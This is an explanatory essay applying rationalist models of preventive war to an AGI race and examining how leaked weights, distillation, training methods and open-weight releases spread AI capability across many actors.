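# Preventive war against one rival when leaked AI capability has spread to many actors

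## What is a preventive war, and what would one over AI aim to stop?

A preventive war is one that a state starts to avoid an expected loss of relative power, rather than to meet an imminent attack. The state that expects to lose power is called the declining state, and the state whose gain it fears is called the rising state, or the rival. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy notes that historians have found this reasoning behind wars across nearly three millennia. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether the same reasoning could apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A government that expected AGI to give a rival lasting superiority might attack while it still could.

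The theory of preventive war developed from cases involving armies, railways and reactors. An AI capability, by contrast, consists largely of information. Its core is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. By the time a state decides to attack, the weights or the methods behind them may already have reached other states, firms and public repositories. It is then doubtful whether defeating one rival would prevent the loss of power the attacker fears.

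### Prevention, pre-emption and sabotage

Preventive war is closely related to pre-emption. A state pre-empts when it believes it is about to be attacked and wants the advantage of striking first. According to Levy, a pre-emptive attacker does not want war but sees no choice, whereas a preventive attacker wants war soon because it expects worse odds later. Writers on AI sometimes confuse the two. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, warns of "pre-emptive war" as one state gets close to developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but a war fought to stop that development would usually be called preventive.

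Force can also stop short of war. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was a limited preventive strike, though Levy points out that such a strike can grow into a full war if the target retaliates. Sabotage is more limited still. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible standoff between major powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side can disable the other's AI projects, for instance by cyberattack, and the threat discourages destabilising projects without open conflict. Sabotage may be worthwhile even if it only delays a project, but a preventive war has to achieve much more than that to be justified.

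### Why two states normally settle

War destroys things that both sides value. If two states know roughly how a war would end, they can agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can each pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Neither will accept less than that, but any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

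Suppose the first of two states would win a war with probability p, and their costs of fighting, as shares of the prize, are c₁ and c₂. Any division that gives the first state between p − c₁ and p + c₂ is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. He assumes leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal exists even over a prize nobody can divide, because the two states could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the costs of fighting. But the loser of the draw need not honour the result.

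A valuable prize therefore does not explain a war on its own. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fail to settle. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, along with a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side would have good reason to break the deal later and no higher authority could enforce it. Preventive war is a case of the commitment problem, and it can break out even between states that agree about which is stronger.

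### How an expected power shift removes the settlement

The prize is still 100 and the cost is still 20 for each side, but the balance of power now changes between two periods. The figures from here on, and the simple models that use them in later sections, are illustrative. They are neither Fearon's nor Powell's, and they are not estimates of any real balance. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period and 0.3 in the second. The first period is short, so nearly all of the 100 lies in the second, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize. The last column shows a milder decline for comparison.

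| | Before the shift | After a large shift | After a smaller shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Value of war to the declining state | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Value of war to the rising state | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Shares for the declining state that both prefer to war | 60 to 100 | 10 to 50 | 30 to 70 |

Before the shift, the declining state can expect 60 from fighting (0.8 × 100 − 20), so it will keep the peace only if it gets more than that. Suppose the rising state promises it 70. Both would do better than by fighting, since the rising state would keep 30 and can expect nothing from a war at this point. After the large shift, however, the rising state can expect 50 from a war, so it would fight rather than honour a promise that leaves it with 30. The declining state would then get at most 50, and little more than 10 if its rival bargains hard. Because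 it foresees this, it attacks while it can still expect 60 from fighting.

Powell's general condition for this breakdown is that the power shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, the value of war to the rising state goes up by 50, while the surplus is only 40, which is what the two sides would together lose by fighting. If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.5, the shift would be 30, and any share between 60 and 70 would suit both sides before and after the shift. Peace would be possible but not certain, because the rising state might still press for more. In Fearon's version, a smaller shift is enough to cause war, because the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it demands that leave the declining state with no more than it could get by fighting.

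The speed of the shift also matters, because a rising state can compensate its rival in advance by conceding everything at stake today. In the example, this would prevent war only if the first period were worth at least 50, half as much as everything that comes after, and only if the rising state later conceded as much as it credibly could. If the shift takes decades, the first period may be worth enough for this to work, but if it takes months, it probably is not.

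In Fearon's model, the declining state fears a bad peace, not necessarily a later invasion. He uses the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. As a remedy, he mentions that a rising state can limit or give away some of its new strength. In classical balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason.

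Scholars differ on how large a part the preventive motive has played in causing wars. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon himself concludes only that in 1914 fear of Russia's growth, combined with other causes, made German leaders much more willing to risk war. Levy cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive was sufficient.

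### What AI might shift

The argument that AI could cause a large, fast power shift rests on the idea that AI systems could help build better ones, which would then improve their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this process might quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a leak-proof missile defence. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI will end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because an attacker could not test such a complex operation in the real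 world and a defender could respond with decoys and other countermeasures. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that perception may matter more than reality, because a state that fears its rival is close to a disarming first strike could be moved to attack even if no such strike is feasible.

In a preventive war over AGI, a state that is behind might attack the leader to prevent a monopoly, or the leader might attack a follower to preserve its own. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low, but higher when the aim is to preserve a monopoly than when it is to prevent one. In a war to preserve a monopoly, the leader is the declining state because its advantage would otherwise shrink, even though it may be the strongest state in the world when it attacks.

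When the state that is behind considers attacking, it is the leader's promise that nobody believes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage from AI. If adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, the paper considers a credible commitment difficult, though perhaps feasible with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If they are uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic, measures of restraint might reassure them enough that they would not go to war. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the possible inducements, a modern counterpart to the territorial compensation that Fearon describes.

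### One rival, and a victory that lasts

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war contain only two states and treat the war as final. In Fearon's model the winner imposes its favourite outcome in every later period, and in Powell's, fighting locks in an expected share of all future benefits. The declining state's 60 in the example depends on both assumptions, because it can collect the whole prize after a victory only if no third party contests it and the defeated rival does not recover.

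Real wars have never exactly fitted the assumption of a single rival. Levy writes that German leaders in 1914 were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France. He expects the preventive motive to be weaker when there are several great powers, partly because a declining state can find allies, and partly because a war that weakens both sides leaves the attacker exposed to another power.

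Copying makes the assumption much less plausible. Unlike territory, the same weights can be held by any number of groups at once, and destroying one copy does nothing to the others. The rival is then one holder among several. A holder is any state, firm or other group that possesses the weights or the methods. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first possessor to others, whether by theft, copying, publication or independent work, and fear of a monopoly can itself drive it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that adversaries of an American superintelligence project might try to keep pace by stealing its research and outputs instead of attacking it. Diffusion is especially awkward for a leader who wants to preserve a monopoly, because the monopoly ends when anyone else can use the capability, whether or not that party is the main rival.

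Victory may not last, either. Levy argues that if the target of a limited strike can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk. A state that lost its laboratories but could get a copy of the weights elsewhere would not have to repeat the research, though it would still need computing power and staff. The attacker's decision would therefore depend heavily on how likely the rival is to get a copy. Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If so, the case for war is weaker, because a rival's lead would be less dangerous and a monopoly won by force would be worth less.

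Powell describes another motive for preventive attack that relies on the same two assumptions. A state may be able to deter its rival and still prefer war, because deterrence costs money every year and a victory might end the expense. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union. But victory saves that money only if the state has no other rivals to deter.

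An attack might still be worthwhile if, for example, the other holders are friendly or lack the computing power to make much of what they have. Suppose that keeping its AI monopoly is worth V = 100 to the leading state and that it loses C = 20 by striking one holder. Against a single rival that can never recover, a strike that was certain to succeed would leave the attacker 80 better off. Once others have the capability, the attacker still loses 20, but success may no longer bring the 100. Whether the strike is worthwhile then depends on what hitting one holder achieves when there are several.

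## When does it pay to attack a single rival that may copy a technology?

In the example of the 100 to be divided, the declining state knew exactly how far its chance of winning would fall, and when. A state that fears a rival will copy its technology can't be certain of either, because the rival may succeed next year, in ten years or never. Bas and Coe (2012) model this situation in *Arms Diffusion and War*. Like Fearon and Powell, they assume two states and a war that settles the dispute for good, but in their model the power shift happens by chance. To cause war, the shift must then be both large and likely to come soon.

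### The model

State A has a new military technology and state B does not. The two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, with no final period. Both value a benefit received next period at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is below 1. In each period one state proposes a division. The other can accept it, turn it down and keep the existing division, or go to war. If there is no war, B then acquires the technology with probability λ.

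War ends the game, and the winner takes the whole benefit in that period and all later ones. Destruction from the war also makes A lose cA and B lose cB in every period from then on. A wins with probability p₁₀ while it alone has the technology, and with the lower probability p₁₁ once both have it.

λ depends on B's technical sophistication and its skill at spying. Bas and Coe assume that B's chance of acquiring the technology does not fall once A succeeds, because B then knows the technology is possible and can try to steal it. They also assume neither state can change λ by any means short of war. The second assumption is reasonable if the technology is worth the investment to B and A cannot monitor B well enough to enforce an agreement not to acquire it.

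In their model, A cannot build up its arms or receive territory as compensation. They argue that if a technology matters enough to cause war, no amount of extra conventional arms will offset it. A would have to obtain territory before B acquired the technology, because A could not credibly threaten war afterwards. But A would still expect to grow weaker relative to B, so it would ask for more territory, and B would soon be giving up so much that its survival was at stake.

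### The most that B can concede

A will attack if war is worth more to it than the best peace B can offer. War gives A an expected p₁₀ − cA each period, which adds up to (p₁₀ − cA)/(1 − δ) over the whole future.

The best peace is one in which B gives up everything until it acquires the technology. B cannot credibly promise more, because it will use its new strength as soon as it has it. From then on no further shift is coming, so the two states can reach a lasting settlement, and A can keep at most p₁₁ + cB per period. (If A insisted on more, B would rather fight.) Writing V for the value of this best peace to A,

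V = 1 + δ × [λ × (p₁₁ + cB)/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ) × V].

A receives 1 now. In the next period it has either dropped to the poorer settlement, with probability λ, or is back where it started. Solving for V and comparing it with the value of war gives Bas and Coe's Proposition 2. A attacks if

p₁₀ − cA + (δ/(1 − δ)) × λ × (p₁₀ − p₁₁) > 1 + (δ/(1 − δ)) × λ × (cA + cB).

Otherwise both states prefer some division to war, and they agree on it at once. The inequality can hold only if the shift in power, p₁₀ − p₁₁, is larger than the combined cost of war. This matches Powell's condition for the breakdown of peace. Bas and Coe add λ, the probability that B acquires the technology in any given period. If λ is very low, A stays at peace however much it would eventually lose.

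In one example, Bas and Coe set p₁₀ = 0.9, p₁₁ = 0.5, both costs at 0.1, δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2. They chose these values to illustrate the model, not to describe any real pair of states. Since δ/(1 − δ) is 9, the condition for war becomes 0.8 + 3.6λ > 1 + 1.8λ, which is true once λ exceeds about 0.11, so A attacks. The table shows how the comparison changes with λ.

| Chance per period that B acquires the technology (λ) | Average number of periods until it does | Value to A of the best peace | Value to A of war | Outcome |
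|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.8 | 8 | Peace |
| 0.10 | 10 | 8.1 | 8 | Peace |
| 0.20 | 5 | 7.4 | 8 | War |
| 0.50 | 2 | 6.7 | 8 | War |

Comparing an attack now with an attack one period later explains the threshold. If A waits, it gets the full benefit of 1 this period instead of the 0.8 it expects from war, a gain of 0.2. But with probability λ, B acquires the technology in the meantime, and A's future is then worth 6 instead of 8. That loss of 2 next period is equivalent to 1.8 today, so waiting is worthwhile as long as 1.8λ is no more than 0.2.

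The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If A would still win with probability 0.6 after B caught up, A would attack only if λ exceeded 0.22. If that probability were 0.7, the shift in power would only equal the combined cost of war, and A would not attack even if B were certain to catch up next period. Patience makes war more likely, because much of what A loses by staying at peace is lost in the future. With δ at 0.95, A would attack once λ exceeded about 0.05.

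### Why A may wait too long

So far λ has been constant, but a research programme usually gets closer to success over time. Bas and Coe therefore also let λ rise from period to period before it levels off. As long as the shift is larger than the combined cost of war, the value of war relative to peace rises with λ (Proposition 4). A may put off fighting while B is far from success and attack only when B gets close.

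B may acquire the technology during this delay. Suppose that, with the other numbers unchanged, B's chance of success is 2 per cent in the first period and rises by two percentage points each period. A would wait for five periods and attack at the start of the sixth, when the chance reached 12 per cent. But there is a 27 per cent probability that B would already have the technology by then, in which case A would have been unlucky despite calculating correctly.

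If a technology spreads without war, the leading state may have thought war was not worth fighting under any circumstances, or it may have been willing to attack later but missed its chance. Bas and Coe think the second possibility may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

### Why B hides its progress

Since A wants to attack just before B succeeds, B has good reason to hide its progress. Bas and Coe compare two extremes. If A can follow B's programme perfectly, it can wait safely until B is about to succeed and then attack. If A can see nothing, it has to estimate B's chances from its own experience of developing the technology and what it knows of B's abilities. The harder the technology is to develop, the wider the range of dates on which B might finish, and the lower its chance of finishing in any given period.

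For example, suppose B will succeed in one of the next 20 periods, all equally likely. If A knew which one, it would attack at the start of that period, and B would never get the technology. If A knew only the range, it would wait for 12 periods, because until then B's chance of success in the coming period is at most one in nine, the threshold in the example. There is a 60 per cent chance that B would have succeeded by then.

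B cannot get the same protection by claiming that its work is going badly. A would ignore the claim because B would make it whether or not it was true. Inspections give A evidence it can check, so a state making slow progress may open its programme to inspectors to avoid an attack. A state that is close to success will put off inspection for as long as it can.

### War before either state has the technology

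Intuitively, the most dangerous time should be when one state has the technology and the other does not. Bas and Coe find that war can also break out earlier. Let p₀₀ be A's chance of winning when neither state has the technology, and p₀₁ its chance when only B has it. Let Δp be the change in A's chance that it should expect next period, averaged over the possibilities that A, B or both acquire the technology. If Δp is negative, so that the future favours B, A attacks when

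p₀₀ − cA − (δ/(1 − δ)) × Δp > 1 + δS.

Here S is A's expected gain from any peace after the technology arrives, compared with fighting later. This is Proposition 5.

In one of Bas and Coe's examples, A starts with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Each period, B has a 25 per cent chance of acquiring the technology and A has only a 1 per cent chance. If B alone had it, A's chance of winning would drop to 10 per cent. A's expected chance of winning therefore falls by about 0.12 in the next period alone. With costs and discounting as before, the left side is about 1.59 and the right side cannot be more than about 1.46, so A attacks at once. But if B got the technology first, there would be peace. A would be too weak to gain by attacking, and its chance of catching up would be only 5 per cent per period, too low for B to start a war over it.

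A also has less reason to wait if it expects to fight later anyway, since S is then smaller. Levy and other scholars had long argued that fear of a later war could motivate an attack now. This could not happen in Fearon's model, where power always shifts in the same direction and the state gaining power has no reason to start a war. In Bas and Coe's model, either state may get the technology first and then attack to protect its monopoly, so each can reasonably fear the other. They suggest that this helps explain the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. Both had nuclear programmes at the time and Israel's was far ahead, although historians dispute how much the programme contributed to the war.

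Leaders will start a war this early only if they know roughly what the technology will do. Egypt and Israel had seen what nuclear weapons meant for other states. Bas and Coe argue that when leaders do not know what the next technology will be, they should expect its effects to be modest, because most new technologies have modest effects. AGI fits neither case neatly, because leaders have a good idea of what the next technology might be, but no one has seen what it would do to the military balance, and experts disagree. A government that averaged over these views would expect a smaller shift than one convinced AGI would be decisive, and would have less reason to attack before anyone had it.

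AI capabilities also arrive in a series of releases, whereas Bas and Coe's main model has just one technology. In an appendix, they let new technologies keep arriving and change the balance at random. They solved this version by computer simulation and found that states were again more likely to attack if they thought a favourable balance would not last.

### Deciding on uncertain intelligence

Bas and Coe assume that A knows B is trying to acquire the technology, and that B has no choice about whether to try. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a state that chooses whether to arm. If its rival can observe this choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the rival may fail to notice, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive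 evidence. A scholar replying to them on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that the investment must take time to have a military effect, because the rival needs that time to attack.

When the target can arm in secret, neither state may be able to settle on a fixed course. If the target never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, but if the rival never attacked without evidence, the target would arm. The result can be an equilibrium in which both act unpredictably, with the rival attacking without evidence just often enough to make the target indifferent between arming and not arming. Suppose a successful secret build-up would be worth five times its cost. If the rival had no chance of detecting the build-up, it would have to attack 80 per cent of the time. If it had an even chance, it would need to attack in only 60 per cent of the cases where it saw nothing.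 In an appendix, Debs and Monteiro show that, within this equilibrium, better detection makes preventive war less likely and reduces the share of wars launched by mistake against a target that had not armed.

A declining state could also pay its rival not to arm. A comment on Duck of Minerva explains that a sufficiently patient declining state would prefer this to taking as much as it can now and facing a stronger rival later. Payment fails if the necessary bribe would leave the declining state worse off than war would, or if that state cannot tell whether its rival has kept the bargain.

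*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a later paper by Bas and Coe, models a hidden programme over time. B must pass through two stages to get a nuclear weapon, and A only sometimes learns which stage B has reached. Unless the two states make a deal, B invests whenever it can. A attacks at once if it learns that B is in the second stage. If it learns that B is still in the first, it can relax for a while. But if enough time passes without news, A may attack on suspicion alone, and some of these wars will be mistakes because B is still in the first stage.

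How suspicious A should become depends on how long each stage usually takes. Bas and Coe give a formula for A's estimate in their online appendix. If B has a 20 per cent chance per period of completing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, A should put the probability that B is in the second stage at 43 per cent after three periods without news and 80 per cent after ten. If the chances are instead 10 and 30 per cent, the estimate never rises above about 26 per cent, because if B had reached the second stage, it would probably have finished it already and A would have seen the weapon.

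Bas and Coe find that making B's work a little harder lowers B's chance of succeeding before A attacks. But if the work gets much harder, A can usually wait longer before attacking, and the extra time generally helps B more than the added difficulty hurts it. Delaying the programme may therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk that B gets the weapon.

In Bas and Coe's later model, better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely but generally makes war as a whole more likely, because B keeps investing regardless and A catches it in the second stage more often. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns*, by contrast, better detection discourages the target from arming. Monitoring therefore prevents war only to the extent that it changes what the rival does.

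Even in the later model, better monitoring can help B. Suppose B has a 20 per cent chance of completing its current stage in each period, and the chance that A learns B's stage rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If A attacks only when it knows that B is in the second stage, B's chance of getting the weapon falls from 56 to 33 per cent. But if A attacks after just one period without news, B's chance rises from about 5 to 7 per cent, because A gets reassuring news more often and holds off.

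Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the outcomes of most encounters between states seeking nuclear weapons and potential attackers. They had to rely mainly on American intelligence for estimates of when a programme would succeed, since they had no estimates from other potential attackers.

In some models, uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee power shifts. Instead, states estimate them from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard models. Jelnov et al. (2017) add uncertainty about the rival's preferences. A full inspection may be a much greater burden for one country than for another, so a country that refuses inspectors may not be hiding a weapon.

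The 2012 model also rules out arms control, although Bas and Coe's later work on nonproliferation deals finds that an agreement is sometimes possible. The two sides can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict, and they are most likely to make one when B's programme is either rudimentary or believed to be close to success. Late deals have to be more generous to B, so if B expects to be offered one, it will turn down an early deal and carry on with its programme.

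### Other holders and second attempts

A's expected 8 from war in the 2012 model, like the declining state's 60 in the earlier example, depends on a final victory over a single rival. Bas and Coe mention limited attacks that would only temporarily reduce B's chance of success. Such an attack would probably be less destructive than a full war, but A might have to repeat it. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out for simplicity, arguing that A would have the same reasons to fight either way.

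In Bas and Coe's own historical data, however, defeated programmes start again. They treat Iraq's nuclear programme as a new one after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iran's as a new one after the last successful Iraqi strike on its Bushehr reactor in 1988. They assume both countries had to return to the first stage. If a defeated state could instead get a working copy of the technology from someone else, A would face the same decision again sooner.

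The model does not include other actors that hold the technology. Outside suppliers affect λ, as European traders did when they sold firearms to Māori tribes in the Musket Wars, but they do not compete with A for the benefits. A third state with the technology would compete, and A would have to make concessions to it even after defeating B. B might also copy from that state, which would raise λ and make an attack seem more urgent even though A would gain less by winning.

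## What spreads when AI capability leaks, and who can use it?

In Bas and Coe's model, a rival either has the technology or lacks it, but the parts of an AI capability can spread separately. A rival might obtain an AI model's weights, the methods its developer used to train it, a large collection of its answers, or only the knowledge that such a model is possible. Each leaves the rival with a different amount of work before its power grows.

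### Weights

Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A state might get them by breaking into the developer's network, recruiting an employee or going through a supplier. But developers themselves published most of the weights now in circulation, as open-weight models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have released some, and several of the strongest recent ones come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A state might even publish weights so that an attack on it would achieve less.

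Nobody can recall weights once they are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can pass copies on, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that the developer cannot monitor. If a single thief keeps stolen weights to itself, the owner could in theory have every copy destroyed, but would first have to find them all.

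Governments could still restrict future open-weight releases. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign the appeal, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

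Weights are an obvious target for spies because a recipient needs only computing power and staff to use them. No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, since a victim might never notice a careful theft, or might notice and prefer to keep quiet.

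For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the needs of AI security. The top-ranked need was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services.

The best-known leak of 2026 gave outsiders access to a model but not to its weights. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, and planned to let only a limited number of companies test it. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced that plan. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents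 it had seen. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, it said it had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors or of any effect on its own systems. A company that discovers this kind of access can cut it off, but it cannot do the same once someone has copied the weights.

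### Outputs

Companies also give away some capability through their products. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies part of the stronger model's ability without needing its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They may call it theft when a competitor does it without permission, although Fortune (2026) notes that the line between theft and standard industry practice is blurred.

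In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee. According to Just Security, it said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

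Competitors made these accusations, and the figures come from Anthropic. Even if they are accurate, they do not show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation rather than their own research.

A developer can stop a rival from collecting its model's outputs by closing suspicious accounts, but it cannot get back the outputs the rival has already stored. To use them, the rival still needs engineers, computing power and a good model of its own to train. It may also miss whatever the stronger model does not show to ordinary users. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is much weaker than the leading American models at cyberattacks. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, leaving little for a competitor to copy.

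Distillation may also get cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

### Methods

Training methods include how a developer selects its data, designs the model, manages a months-long training run and improves the model afterwards. They spread through published papers, employees who change jobs and espionage. They also spread through suppliers. Fortune reports that the group that gained access to Mythos Preview used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training.

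Even if a court orders a former employee to return documents, competitors will still know any methods they have already learned. But these methods are of little use without data, experienced engineers and enough computing power to train a model.

A recipient that has these can use methods to replace much of the computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Moonshot used little more than a quarter as many for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many tests, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. Better methods probably explain much of the difference, though better data and distillation may have contributed.

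### Knowledge that something is possible

When a developer demonstrates a capability, it shows others that the capability is possible, and nobody can take that knowledge back. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. Competitors still have to do all the research, but they no longer risk spending billions on something impossible, and they know roughly where to look.

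It is hard to say how much time this knowledge saves, because competitors usually learn other things at the same time. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model designed to reason through a problem before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek may have gained a lot from simply knowing that the approach worked. But it also had skilled researchers, and Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

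### How long leaked weights stay valuable

Leaked weights are a fixed copy, so they fall behind as other developers release better models. Suppose a state had stolen the weights of GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released it, 7 August 2025. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. (The margins of error overlap, so the two are best treated as equal.) Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158. After eight months, the stolen model would have been behind the frontier and no better than one that anyone could download for free.

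A thief who took the weights before release, or who knew how to improve them, would have had a longer advantage. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run (quoted in noze's company blog post *GLM-5.3*, 2026). By October, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Good methods can therefore keep an old set of weights competitive for a while, and they also help build its replacement.

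### Who can use a leak?

An actor that holds leaked AI capability also needs computing power, staff and organisation to turn it into power. An actor that has all of these is called an "effective holder" here, which is not an established term. Whether a holder is effective depends on what it wants to do.

Running one copy of a frontier-scale model takes fairly modest equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 of them could hold the model, with a few more needed to store intermediate results as it runs. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would halve the number of chips needed to hold them.

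A user can also run an open-weight model in the cloud without owning the chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, on cloud-based H200 and newer B200 chips. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack, with 100 million tokens (fragments of text) processed, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

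For some purposes, almost anyone who has a leaked AI capability can use it effectively. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Small groups may not need rented chips for long. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

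Changing the balance between major powers requires much more. A government that wanted AI to do the work of many engineers, analysts and weapons designers would have to run a huge number of tasks at once. For illustration, if 20 chips could handle 100 tasks at once, a million tasks would take 200,000 chips. The government would also have to connect the model to its own systems, test it and reorganise its staff around it.

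Training a successor can take as much computing power as training the original model. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is about 50 times higher, at 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H200, 2,800 chips could train DeepSeek V4 Pro in 100 days, while Grok 4 would need about 145,000. Experiments and failed runs would add to both numbers. Many governments could buy or rent a few thousand chips, but very few could assemble 145,000.

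The larger number overstates what it takes to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index, although it came out only six months later and used little more than 1 per cent as much computing power. A follower with good methods can match a recent frontier model with far less computing power, but it may be unable to take the lead or to run its model on the same scale as the leader.

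### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models show roughly what anyone with enough computing power can do. Recent estimates put these models four to eight months behind the frontier.

| Measured by | Published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, on a general index | 4 months on average |
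| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, on furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch calculated its average lag of four months by taking the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each one, it found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The test was generous to open-weight models, which counted as level if they came out ahead in just 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average at three months.

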